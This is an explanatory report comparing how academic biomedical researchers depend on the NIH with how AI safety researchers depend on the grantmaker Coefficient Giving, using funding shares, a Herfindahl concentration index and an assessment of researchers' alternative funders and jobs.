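# Dependence on one funder: the NIH in biomedicine and Open Philanthropy in AI safety

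## What are the two funders, and why compare them?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the United States government's medical research agency, and most academic biomedical researchers in the country rely on it for grants. Many people who work on AI safety outside companies and governments rely in a similar way on Coefficient Giving, a private grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing grave harm. The NIH has dominated its field for about 75 years, so its record may show how a dominant funder affects the researchers who depend on it. It is unclear how much of that evidence applies to AI safety, because the two funders differ in size, age and how they choose grants.

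### Monopsony, and why counting funders is not enough

A monopsony is a market with one buyer. If a valley has thirty dairy farms and one creamery, and is too remote for milk to reach any other buyer fresh, the creamery can pay less than it would if it had a rival. It can also dictate terms, such as the breed of cow or the feed. In research, power over terms matters more than power over price. Scientists seldom haggle with a funder over pay, but a funder without rivals strongly influences which questions anyone studies, and for how long.

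Pure monopsonies are rare. In a near-monopsony, other funders exist, but few could replace the main one for most grantees. The number of funders is a poor guide to whether a field is a near-monopsony. Suppose two fields each have five funders and $100 million a year. In the first, each funder gives $20 million, while in the second, the largest gives $80 million and the other four give $5 million each. A laboratory that needs $2 million a year and loses its main grant would need a tenth of another funder's budget in the first field, but 40% in the second. If ten such laboratories lost their grants at once in the second field, they would need the entire combined budget of the four small funders.

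Counting funders can mislead in other ways too. Small funders may follow the large one's judgment or get their money from it, in which case five funders make fewer than five independent judgments. Conversely, one funder may contain several offices that decide separately, so a researcher refused by one can try the others. A researcher whom a company would hire also needs a second funder less than one with no such offer. In biomedicine, private industry spends more than double what the NIH does, according to the National Academies' *The State of the U.S. Biomedical and Health Research Enterprise* (2024). "Near-monopsony" therefore describes the position of academic researchers in biomedicine, not biomedical research as a whole.

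### The National Institutes of Health

The NIH consists of 27 institutes and centers plus an Office of the Director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). Most institutes cover a disease or a part of the body; the best known is the National Cancer Institute. In an earlier edition of the report, the Service counted 24 of the 27 as supporting research programs and noted that almost all of the agency's money comes from one annual appropriations bill.

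Congress is therefore the source of the money and decides the amount every year. For fiscal year 2026 the President proposed a 40% cut. Congress instead passed a 0.9% increase, according to the *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bills* by COSSA, an association of social science societies. Mark Skinner, writing for the research-policy organisation SSTI, put the total for the institutes and centers at $47.216 billion. So a researcher with an NIH grant depends on political decisions as well as the judgment of scientists.

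Nobody planned for the NIH to become this large. Before the Second World War, the main funders of biomedical research after industry were private philanthropies, the most important of which was the Rockefeller Foundation. This history comes from Sampat's *The history and political economy of NIH peer review* (2023) and a later chapter by the same health-policy scholar. During the war, a federal Committee on Medical Research paid universities and hospitals to work on malaria, penicillin and other military problems. When the committee wound down, the NIH took over its 46 remaining contracts. According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, the agency recruited Cassius Van Slyke, who was recovering from a heart attack, to run the new grants program and assured him that it would take no more than two hours a day. The NIH budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965.

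The NIH also inherited the committee's way of choosing projects. In wartime, panels of civilian specialists graded each proposal for scientific feasibility, and the committee then asked whether the work would help win the war. The panels reviewed 951 proposals and recommended 638, of which 593 became contracts. The NIH still judges merit and usefulness separately, and NIH's *The Peer Review Process* calls this the "dual review system."

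When a cell biologist at a university applies to the NIH, the application goes to a study section, a panel of outside scientists that the NIH's Center for Scientific Review usually organises. At least three members write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9. The panel generally discusses only applications whose average preliminary score falls in the better half. After the discussion, every voting member enters a score, including those who wrote no critique, and the average becomes the application's overall impact score. These details come from NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026).

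The study section scores and critiques applications but does not decide which ones to fund. Program staff at the institute that would fund the project weigh the reviews against the institute's priorities and draw up a funding plan. An advisory council of outside scientists, and sometimes members of the public, then looks at the plan for applications that serve those priorities. The council makes recommendations, and the institute's director makes the final decision (NIH Center for Scientific Review, 2022).

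Of these steps, the study section has been the hardest for most applicants. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) cannot award a grant without its council's recommendation, but NIAID's *Second-Level Review* calls the council stage "a small step" for an applicant who already has a fundable score. About half of the institutes used to turn study section scores into a payline, a cut-off below which they normally funded applications. NIH (2025) then announced that institutes would stop relying on paylines and weigh scores alongside other considerations.

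The NIH's peer review system has grown along with its budget. Sampat counts 21 study sections and about 800 applications a year in 1946, compared with more than 250 study sections and nearly 60,000 applications by 2023.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving began as advice to Cari Tuna and her partner Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. In 2011 the couple were setting up a foundation, Good Ventures, and met with GiveWell, which researches which charities do the most good, to learn how to spend the foundation's money well. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the meeting led to a joint project, GiveWell Labs, to look into any cause that seemed unusually promising. The project took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in 2019. According to a page that GiveWell still updates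 (GiveWell, 2017), Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's.

Open Philanthropy took its latest name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director writes that for most of its history the organisation had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that the old name no longer fitted an organisation that wanted to serve many donors. On the same day, Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that its program areas would become funds to which other donors could contribute.

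Most of the money still comes from Good Ventures. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from other donors, so Good Ventures provided roughly four-fifths. Its share within AI safety could be higher or lower and can't be worked out from the total, because the two large multi-donor funds that Coefficient Giving had launched before it changed its name are for lead poisoning and economic growth.

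AI safety is one of more than a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving funds, alongside farm animal welfare, global health and others. Its grants for technical AI safety research came to $157 million in 2025, roughly a three-hundredth of the NIH budget. It picks causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, meaning how little philanthropic money a cause already attracts. A grantmaker that seeks out fields with few other donors will often be the largest donor in them, at least for a while. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when few philanthropists took the subject seriously, and its importance to the field is partly a result of that early start. It now says that it offers donors custom portfolios of grants in areas where it thinks more diverse funding is especially important.

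Coefficient Giving makes grant decisions in fewer steps than the NIH. Staff investigate and recommend grants, and several legal entities, including the Good Ventures Foundation, award the money. *Our Structure* lists four board members for the company that employs the grantmaking staff: the two main donors, Tuna (the chair) and Moskovitz, along with Hassenfeld and Berger. It describes no standing panel of outside scientists comparable to an NIH study section. The budget depends on the two donors' fortune and intentions rather than a yearly vote, and they have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes.

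### Two opposite lessons from the NIH

The comparison can be used to reassure people about AI safety's dependence on one funder or to warn them about it. In both arguments below, the people named are discussing the NIH and biomedicine, and this report extends their reasoning to AI safety.

The reassuring argument is that AI safety's dependence on one funder is an ordinary condition of research and no cause for alarm, because American biomedical scientists have had a dominant funder, the NIH, for generations and have done very well. Sampat credits NIH-supported research with contributions to hundreds of drugs and therapies, including the antiretrovirals that changed the course of the HIV epidemic, and to Covid-19 vaccines. He reports that people have long called the agency the "crown jewel" of the federal government. The National Academy of Medicine's *Government Funded Health and Biomedical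 Research Is Irreplaceable* defends government support by linking it to long-term projects and basic discoveries that industry then turns into treatments.

The achievements are real, but they mostly show that the money was worth spending. They do not show that it was better, or even harmless, for so much of it to come from one agency, since nobody can observe what would have happened if five agencies had given out the same billions. In 1958 a government committee under Stanhope Bayne-Jones, a former dean of medicine at Yale, rated the value of federal medical research very highly but still stressed that universities and the public needed a diverse set of funders, including industry and philanthropy. If NIH money is "irreplaceable", that is also a risk, because a scientist who loses it is in serious trouble.

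People who see the NIH as a warning point to its effects on science and scientists. By the 1970s, in the words of the political scientist Don Price, some universities had become "addicted to federal support". An internal NIH team reported in 1976 that some scientists thought peer review "favors the support of traditional, conservative, orthodox research", although the team itself judged the system sound overall. The same year a presidential panel rejected the charge that peer review had produced a "self-perpetuating oligarchy" but accepted that the system was elitist. More recently, Buck (2025) argues for sweeping reform in *Fixing the Engine of American Science*, blaming outdated structures and inefficient grant processes. *Where are the NIH's Funding Priorities?*, from the think tank American Action Forum, holds that the agency's choices "dictate the state of research" at home and abroad.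 Bloomfield argues in a law article that the NIH also uses its money, data and prestige to shape research ethics, laboratory safety and workplace relations. On this view, AI safety researchers can expect the same from Coefficient Giving, perhaps sooner, since their field is small.

If NIH-funded science is too cautious, the cause could be the dominance of one funder, panels that need broad agreement among established scientists, or a shortage of money that makes everyone choose safe bets. The 1976 team thought the shortage was part of the explanation. Coefficient Giving is dominant like the NIH but may not share the other two features, in which case the NIH's faults would be poor predictors of Coefficient Giving's. People also disagree about how much power NIH officials hold. A technology executive called NIH funding Stalinist and top-down. In reply, an article from Penn LDI, a health economics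 institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that officials rarely override the outside panels and that the NIH is not the only funder of basic medical research.

The two lessons are also not strict opposites, because dependence on one funder could be both common and damaging. In that case, biomedicine would have the same problem as AI safety, and its example would not be reassuring.

### Four tests of dependence

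Whether either lesson applies to AI safety turns on how alike the two kinds of dependence are. Four features can be compared.

- Share of money. What fraction of the field's grants comes from the main funder? The answer changes with the boundary of the field, as the size of industry spending in biomedicine shows, so the two shares are comparable only if both leave out company research or both include it.
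- Exit options. An exit option is a realistic alternative source of money or employment for a researcher whom the main funder turns down. A company job counts, but only partly if the researcher has to drop the original project to take it.
- Independent deciders. How many people or offices can say yes without another's consent? The NIH's institutes and study sections may give an applicant several separate chances inside one agency. A private grantmaker with a small staff may give one, whatever its share of the money.
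- Grant length. A researcher with five secure years can afford to disappoint the funder for a while, and one who must reapply every year cannot. The worry is older than the modern NIH. When the Rockefeller Foundation moved towards project grants of three to five years, after 1928, the head of its medical program, Alan Gregg, feared that they would make researchers timid and turn the foundation into "a huge dispensary of chicken feed".

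## How much of each field's money comes from the main funder?

The NIH provides about a quarter of American biomedical research money if you count drug companies' own spending, and more than half if you count only federal money. Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of AI safety grants in 2025 and may provide about 54% in 2026. Those percentages leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, so they aren't comparable to the NIH's quarter, which includes company spending.

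### The NIH's share of biomedical research

The broadest total for biomedical research funding includes industry spending. The National Academies found that the NIH accounted for less than a third of combined NIH and industry spending in 2019. The economist Mark Pauly gives rougher numbers in his Penn LDI column: an NIH budget of over $40 billion, a similar amount in basic research by drug companies in the United States, and another $100 billion or more in company spending on clinical trials. The NIH's share is about 25% if its fiscal year 2026 budget of $47.2 billion replaces Pauly's figure. Including other federal agencies, venture capital and philanthropy would lower that share further.

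Most of the drug companies' research money goes to clinical trials, which test products that already exist. Without the trials, Pauly's figures for the NIH and the companies are about equal, so the NIH pays for roughly half of their combined spending on basic research. This is approximate, because Pauly was writing an opinion column and gives only "an estimate" of the companies' basic research.

Industry's spending is also divided among many companies, while the NIH is one agency. The 20 pharmaceutical companies with the largest research budgets spent $139 billion on research in 2022, or about $7 billion each on average. The NIH's budget is several times that average. The National Academies therefore call the government the largest single investor in biomedical research, and industry the sector that invests the most.

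The National Academies describe federal funding for biomedical research as coming mostly through the NIH, so the NIH's share of that funding is above one half. For an academic, though, the total that matters most is what universities spend on biomedical research. The NIH's share of that must be far above a quarter, since industry concentrates on products rather than discovery and philanthropy is still small. A reasonable guess is half or somewhat more, depending on how much of their own money universities count as research spending.

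Philanthropy is unlikely to change this soon. Between 2005 and 2010, science philanthropy grew by about 5% a year, while federal funding for university research grew by less than 1%. At those rates, a source that gave a tenth as much as the federal government would need almost 60 years to catch up.

### Thirteen funders of AI safety

The figures for AI safety come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of grantmakers for people who want to apply for money, donate it or help give it away. Manifund is itself a small funder, a platform on which anyone can post a project and ask for donations. Its 1 November edition has these amounts, in millions of dollars:

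| Funder | Background | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Money mainly from Good Ventures | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from over a dozen donors | not given | 100 |
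| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor Jan Beckers | not given | 10 |
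| Manifund | Donors on an open platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving's $409 million is 72% of the total for 2025, and its expected $1 billion is 54% of the total for 2026. Its share falls because other funders' giving grows faster, from $157 million to $852 million. More than a third of that increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 would be 62%.

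The 2026 column is partly guesswork, as the entry for Longview shows. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated Longview's figure at about $350 million by doubling the growth in the total on Longview's website between year-end and June. The November figure of $200 million comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Coefficient Giving's share hardly changed between the editions, from 56% of $1.78 billion to 54% of $1.85 billion, but only because the later edition added new funders and raised the estimates for some others while cutting Longview's.

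### Where the $1 billion comes from

Manifund took the $1 billion figure from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), a recruiting post by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. Muehlhauser expected about that much in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, and more from dozens of other funders that Coefficient Giving advises.

In Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the $1 billion covers both AI and biosecurity, which would make the AI part smaller. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its later announcement from September 2026, mostly settles the matter. It counts biosecurity separately and reports that the organisation is on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. In August alone the organisation committed $352 million, about as much as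 the $351 million it reports for all of 2025.

These are commitments, though, and some cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Counting only one year of each grant would lower the 2026 figure by about $80 million and the share to 52%. Other large grants may also run for several years, so researchers could have well below $1 billion to spend in 2026.

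Outsiders can't yet check most of the billion grant by grant. When Manifund last counted, Coefficient Giving's public database listed about $287 million for 2026 under the two relevant funds. It did not include Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

### How much the 2025 share could be off

The $409 million for 2025 covers governance, policy and training as well as technical safety research, so it is much more than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving gave for technical safety research alone that year. Manifund got the $409 million by adding $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics, so some of the $85 million may have gone to work other than AI safety. If none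 of the $85 million were counted, Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 would be 67%.

The share could also be higher. Coefficient Giving's figure of $351 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and it's unclear whether that includes the $140 million or more that its AI governance team moved in 2025. The share is 69% if it does and 76% if it doesn't, because Coefficient Giving's total would then be about $491 million. The published grant data also change. Over two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving re-dated or reclassified some grants.

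Including the funders missing from the 2025 column would lower Coefficient Giving's share slightly. Astralis has no entry for that year, although it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it gave $30 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would be 69%. So the 2025 share was probably between two-thirds and three-quarters.

This degree of dominance may be fairly new. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, quotes a funding overview that put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending at about $46 million in 2023 and called the organisation "probably the largest funder of AI safety in the world". The Survival and Flourishing Fund organised $33 million of gifts that year, most of them for AI safety, so Open Philanthropy's total was less than one and a half times as large. In 2025 the ratio was nearly twelve to one. The comparison is loose because the $46 million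 may use a narrower definition of AI safety than the later figures. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is already $168 million.

### Double counting and guesses in 2026

The table lists some money under two names, and some under a name other than the donor's. Moskovitz provides $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he was expected to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding both to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion raises the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune's share of the total from 54% to 56%. BlueDot Impact received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and now makes grants of its own. Removing all $11 million of BlueDot's money from the table would change the share by less than one percentage point.

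Wrong guesses about the other large funders would change Coefficient Giving's share more. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a category that includes biological and cyber defence as well as model safety. Manifund extrapolated from this to $250 million for the year, but by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million across all its focus areas, including animal welfare. If the OpenAI Foundation gave only $130 million and Macroscopic spent half of its budget on AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share would be 59%. If Longview instead moved the $350 million in the earlier estimate, the share would be 50%. The multiyear grants could lower it further, so the 2026 share can't be estimated more precisely than about half, perhaps 60%.

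### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of everyone in a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A field with a single funder has an index of 10,000, the maximum. Five funders with 20% each give an index of 5 × 400 = 2,000. If one of the five has 80% and the others have 5% each, the index is 6,400 + 4 × 25 = 6,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is about 1.5 for the field with the 80% funder.

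The index for 2025 is about 5,400, equivalent to a field with fewer than two equal funders. Coefficient Giving's 72.2% share contributes about 5,220 points, Longview's 10.6% contributes 112, and the remaining funders together add fewer than 80. For 2026 the index is about 3,300, equivalent to three equal funders. Using the earlier edition's figures, it would have been about 3,800.

If the NIH provided 25% of all American biomedical research money and twenty equal companies provided the rest, the index would be only about 900. If only federal money is counted, the NIH's share of over half contributes more than 2,500 points by itself. Biomedicine is about as concentrated as AI safety when measured by federal funding, and far less so when measured by all funding.

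The index is at least less misleading than a count of funders. Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants, covered over 700 funders at its launch, according to *Announcing Trace*, and more than 800 by November 2026, but most of them are too small to affect the index much. Trace's data are also rough. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels, and that the totals for funders who don't report their giving are guesses.

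But the index has serious gaps. It treats Longview, Astralis and the rest as unconnected to Coefficient Giving, although Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders and may influence money listed under another funder. It also treats AI safety as one market. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe, and Macroscopic on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, so a researcher in another specialty may face a more concentrated market than the index implies. The index also doesn't measure whether any of these funders would accept a given researcher.

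Funders can also lose money together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Chen (2026) suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn, Moskovitz, the OpenAI Foundation and employees at the leading AI companies all depend heavily on AI. Chen asks how likely those companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who commented on a draft reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher. If every funder then cut its grants by 80%, the Herfindahl index would not change. Another commenter thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. Congress can cut the NIH's budget, but that budget isn't tied to the share prices of the companies whose products NIH grantees study.

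### Adding companies and governments

The AI safety figures so far cover only grants, mostly philanthropic ones. Manifund's bulletin also mentions company and government money that its table leaves out. The chip maker NVIDIA has committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which supplies AI training data, has committed $5 million. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS. Adding all of this to the 2026 total, as if the institute's pool were spent in a single year, would lower Coefficient Giving's share to about 51%. AI Forge, a joint program of the American defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would lower it a little more,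 with awards of about $1.5 million each.

The larger omission from a list of grantmakers is what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spend on salaries and computing for their own safety researchers. Safety work is also hard to separate from product work, since a filter that stops a chatbot from helping a criminal is arguably both. Still, it's easy to calculate how much difference the missing money would make.

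| Company and government spending not in the table | Coefficient Giving's share of the 2026 total |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| $500 million | 43% |
| $1 billion | 35% |
| $2.1 billion | 25% |

Coefficient Giving would have the same share of AI safety funding as the NIH has of all biomedical research funding if companies and governments spent about $2.1 billion a year on AI safety, enough for 2,100 people at $1 million each for pay and computing. Actual spending could be higher or lower, depending mostly on how broadly one defines safety. The two funders could therefore have similar shares when company research is counted in both fields. If it is excluded, both provide around half or more of the money, and Coefficient Giving's share was considerably higher than that as recently as 2025.

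### New donors, possibly the same grantmaker

These proportions could change quickly after 2026. Anthropic listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Only part of that will go to AI safety, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But if AI safety received 1% of the founders' pledge in a single year, that $1.1 billion would exceed Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for 2026.

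Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding may not shrink as more donors arrive. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it will be one of the two main vehicles for the new philanthropy, with the OpenAI Foundation. If Anthropic's founders and employees give through Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures will provide a smaller share of the money, but the same grantmaking staff will handle at least as much of the field's money as before.

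## Where can a researcher go if the main funder says no?

A biomedical researcher whom the NIH turns down can try many other funders, but few of them will support a whole academic laboratory year after year. AI safety has fewer funders, and whether they can replace Coefficient Giving depends on the applicant. An individual can often get by on a small grant or take a job at an AI company, but a nonprofit that needs tens of millions of dollars has perhaps four funders to ask.

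### Why medical schools want an R01

The R01, the standard NIH grant to an investigator, is large enough to run an independent laboratory for four or five years. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, call R01s a requirement for keeping a laboratory viable over the long run. Without outside money, a lab may have to close and lay off its staff, and its head may also lose their job. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, interviewed six heads of NIH-funded laboratories, all of whom said that an R01 had few good substitutes or none.

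A foundation grant the same size as an NIH R01 grant would keep a scientist's lab open but might do less for their promotion. An R01 is a credential because a panel of outside specialists has rated the work highly, and Ohio State's College of Medicine has listed renewal of an R01 among its criteria for tenure. Many medical schools also expect their scientists to cover much of their own salaries from grants, and the NIH pays the school overhead on top of the cost of the research.

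The sums needed aren't enormous. In the data that Tham and colleagues used, laboratories with a single R01 received an average of about $500,000 a year from the NIH. Most of the spending went on people. A year before its grant ran out, the median lab paid $13,900 a month to staff and $900 to suppliers. A funder with a few hundred thousand dollars a year to spare could rescue any one of these labs, but not hundreds of them.

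### Trying the NIH again

The nearest option is to apply to the NIH again. A scientist can revise and resubmit the application, or submit a new one to a different institute whose priorities it also fits. Either way takes time. NIAID tells applicants to expect 8 to 20 months between the due date and the award, even if they succeed on the first try. Tham and colleagues estimate that, among R01s the NIH eventually renewed, each extra resubmission raised the chance of a funding gap of more than 30 days by 12 percentage points.

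It still makes sense to keep applying, because success depends partly on luck. One lab head in the interviews said that about a tenth of their applications succeeded, and that some of the funded ideas were "sort of lousy" while some very good ones were rejected.

Trying again works less well when the whole agency is making fewer awards. According to *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), a report from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, the NIH issued 12,588 grants in 2025, compared with an average of 16,099 a year over the previous decade. It awarded 24% fewer R01s, or 1,319 fewer than expected, and the decline reached almost every field of biology and medicine. An applicant rejected by one institute that year couldn't count on another having the money to fund them.

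### Biomedical money from outside the NIH

Other federal agencies mostly have narrower requirements than the NIH. The National Science Foundation funds basic biology but normally turns away work aimed at a particular disease. The Department of Veterans Affairs funds its own staff, and the Defense Department runs medical programs on topics that Congress chooses. The National Academies list several agencies and programs that help turn discoveries into treatments, including the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which backs vaccines, drugs and tests for public health emergencies. Two other programs are for small businesses, so a cell biologist with a rejected R01 would have to start a company or team up with one to use them.

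The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is probably the most attractive private alternative. In his Penn LDI column, Pauly says it generously funds "people not proposals" by picking promising researchers and giving them a large budget to use as they see fit. They stay at their own universities and can change direction without writing a new application. But Hughes holds a competition only every few years and chooses a few dozen people at most. Even if every winner in one round had just lost an R01, Hughes would have replaced only 2% or 3% of the R01s lost in 2025. It also looks for outstanding records, so it is a better option for a leading researcher than for an assistant professor whose first application has failed.

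Foundations devoted to one disease are open to more people. They often reserve awards for scientists early in their careers, and many of their grants are smaller or shorter than an R01, so applicants tend to use them to gather the preliminary results that an NIH panel will want to see. Grateful patients also give money. According to the National Academies, these gifts often go to an individual researcher, who then has more freedom over what to study. Large gifts and endowments can also pay for early-stage research that much federal money can't support. But donors often have narrow, personal interests, so one who cares about Parkinson's disease is little help to a kidney researcher.

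Universities sometimes offer bridge money to a lab that is between grants. The lab heads Tham and colleagues interviewed doubted that it would be enough to avoid losing staff. A grants administrator said universities were more willing to pay for one-time purchases, such as equipment, than for salaries. A university may also need to believe that outside money is coming before it will help. Bridge money is therefore more useful to a scientist whose grant is late than to one whom the NIH has rejected outright.

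Of the alternatives, industry has the most money, but its funding changes the research the most. Drug companies and venture capital firms have to earn a return, which limits the science they can support. Pauly thinks that both are moving closer to basic research in search of ideas to patent, and that they would spend more on it if the NIH cut back. That might help a scientist whose discovery could become a drug within a few years, but it would do little for someone who studies how yeast cells divide. A company may also hire the scientist but not want the project, and a patent can restrict who else can build on the results.

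Some scientists turn to other funders before anyone has rejected them. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that a lab often runs several projects at once, and that its head may use another source to pay for a risky idea rather than propose it to a funder who seems likely to penalise it. So even a modest second grant can give a well-funded scientist some freedom to pursue risky ideas.

### Jobs and grants in AI safety

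For a researcher with the right technical skills, a job at an AI company is the best-paid option and often the easiest to find. It is also more restrictive than most, because the company chooses which questions its safety team studies and controls what the team publishes. Some work can't move inside a company. Nobody can audit Anthropic independently while on its payroll, and a campaigner for limits on AI development will find few openings at OpenAI. Company jobs also help individual researchers more than they help organisations. If a safety nonprofit loses its main grant, its engineers may all find work while its research program disappears.

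Researchers can also work for government institutes. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute can test a company's models without working for the company, but officials set the priorities and may withhold findings that bear on national security. The institute also makes grants through its Alignment Project. The American program AI Forge makes grants of about $1.5 million, which would fund a university group for several years.

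A permanent university post offers the most freedom to choose a subject and publish the results. The university pays the professor's salary but seldom covers doctoral students or large amounts of computing, so a professor still needs grants, though less urgently than an independent researcher does. Without a grant, a university may not be an option for a doctoral student or a postdoc.

The remaining options are other grantmakers. Dividing each funder's 2025 total by the number of grants Manifund counted gives an average grant size, which is a rough guide to whom that funder can help.

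| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 226 | $1.8 million | Organisations and large projects |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 89 | $390,000 | Small and medium-sized nonprofits |
| Schmidt Sciences | 27 | $370,000 | University groups |
| Manifund | 234 | $26,000 | Individuals and new projects |

Grant sizes vary a lot around these averages, and some grants cover several years. Still, the averages suggest that these funders could replace a small Coefficient Giving grant much more easily than a large one.

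Individuals have the most choice. Projects on Manifund can receive money within days, but everything about the grant is public, which may deter people doing sensitive work. BlueDot Impact makes fast grants to individuals and new projects. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make grants of $5,000 to $200,000, often to independent researchers. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give about $4 million in 2026, enough for forty grants of $100,000. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund looks for urgent gaps, so it may suit a group whose money has suddenly run out.

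An academic group can try Schmidt Sciences, which focuses on university research and also supports work on making AI more capable or more useful. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a better fit for a small nonprofit. Jaan Tallinn's priorities for it include liability laws, off-switches and other ways to restrict AI, so it may welcome projects that no AI company would host. But its 2026 application deadlines fell between April and July, so a nonprofit that lost its grant in August would have missed them all. Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year, partly to make applying faster.

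A large nonprofit's main alternatives are Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Longview moves most of its money by recommending grants to wealthy donors, which favours organisations with a record that donors can check. An alignment group applying to the OpenAI Foundation would compete with projects on biological defence, cyber defence and how AI affects young people. The foundation also owns part of OpenAI, so a grantee who published a serious fault in the company's models would know that their funder stood to lose money.

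### Could anyone else pay most of the bill?

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, proposed a stricter test of dependence in 2026. He asks whether any other funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one stopped funding it. He thinks the answer is often no for grantees of Coefficient Giving, in AI safety and elsewhere. One program officer's uncertain judgment can then decide whether an organisation survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He would rather see two grantmakers of Coefficient Giving's present size than one twice as large.

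Lewars discloses that he has an interest in this argument. He runs an advisory firm for donors and a small grantmaking fund, both of which could gain if new donors spread their money around, and he tells readers to discount his views accordingly. But anyone can apply his test to the published figures.

Redwood Research's grant from Coefficient Giving is worth at least $35 million a year. If that covers the whole budget, a new majority funder would have to provide more than $17.5 million a year. That is about 9% of the money Longview is likely to direct in 2026, 27% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's expected total and 88% of Schmidt Sciences'. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could theoretically afford it, but the grant would be about 45 times its average grant in 2025. So Redwood could probably turn only to Longview, the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic or Astralis, and only if they wanted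 to fund its kind of research. An independent researcher who lives on $100,000 a year could replace a main funder much more easily, since almost any funder in the field could pay more than half of that.

Grantees would find it harder to replace Coefficient Giving's money if it dropped many of them at once. In 2025, the other funders in Manifund's table could not have covered half of Coefficient Giving's total even by dropping all their own grantees. In 2026, covering half would take 59% of what they expect to give, which would be a disaster for the grantees they already support.

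A single biomedical lab does better on the same test than Redwood. A foundation could become the majority funder of a typical lab with one R01 by giving it more than $250,000 a year, and quite a few foundations could do that. The field as a whole fails the test because no private donor could supply half of the NIH's $47 billion every year.

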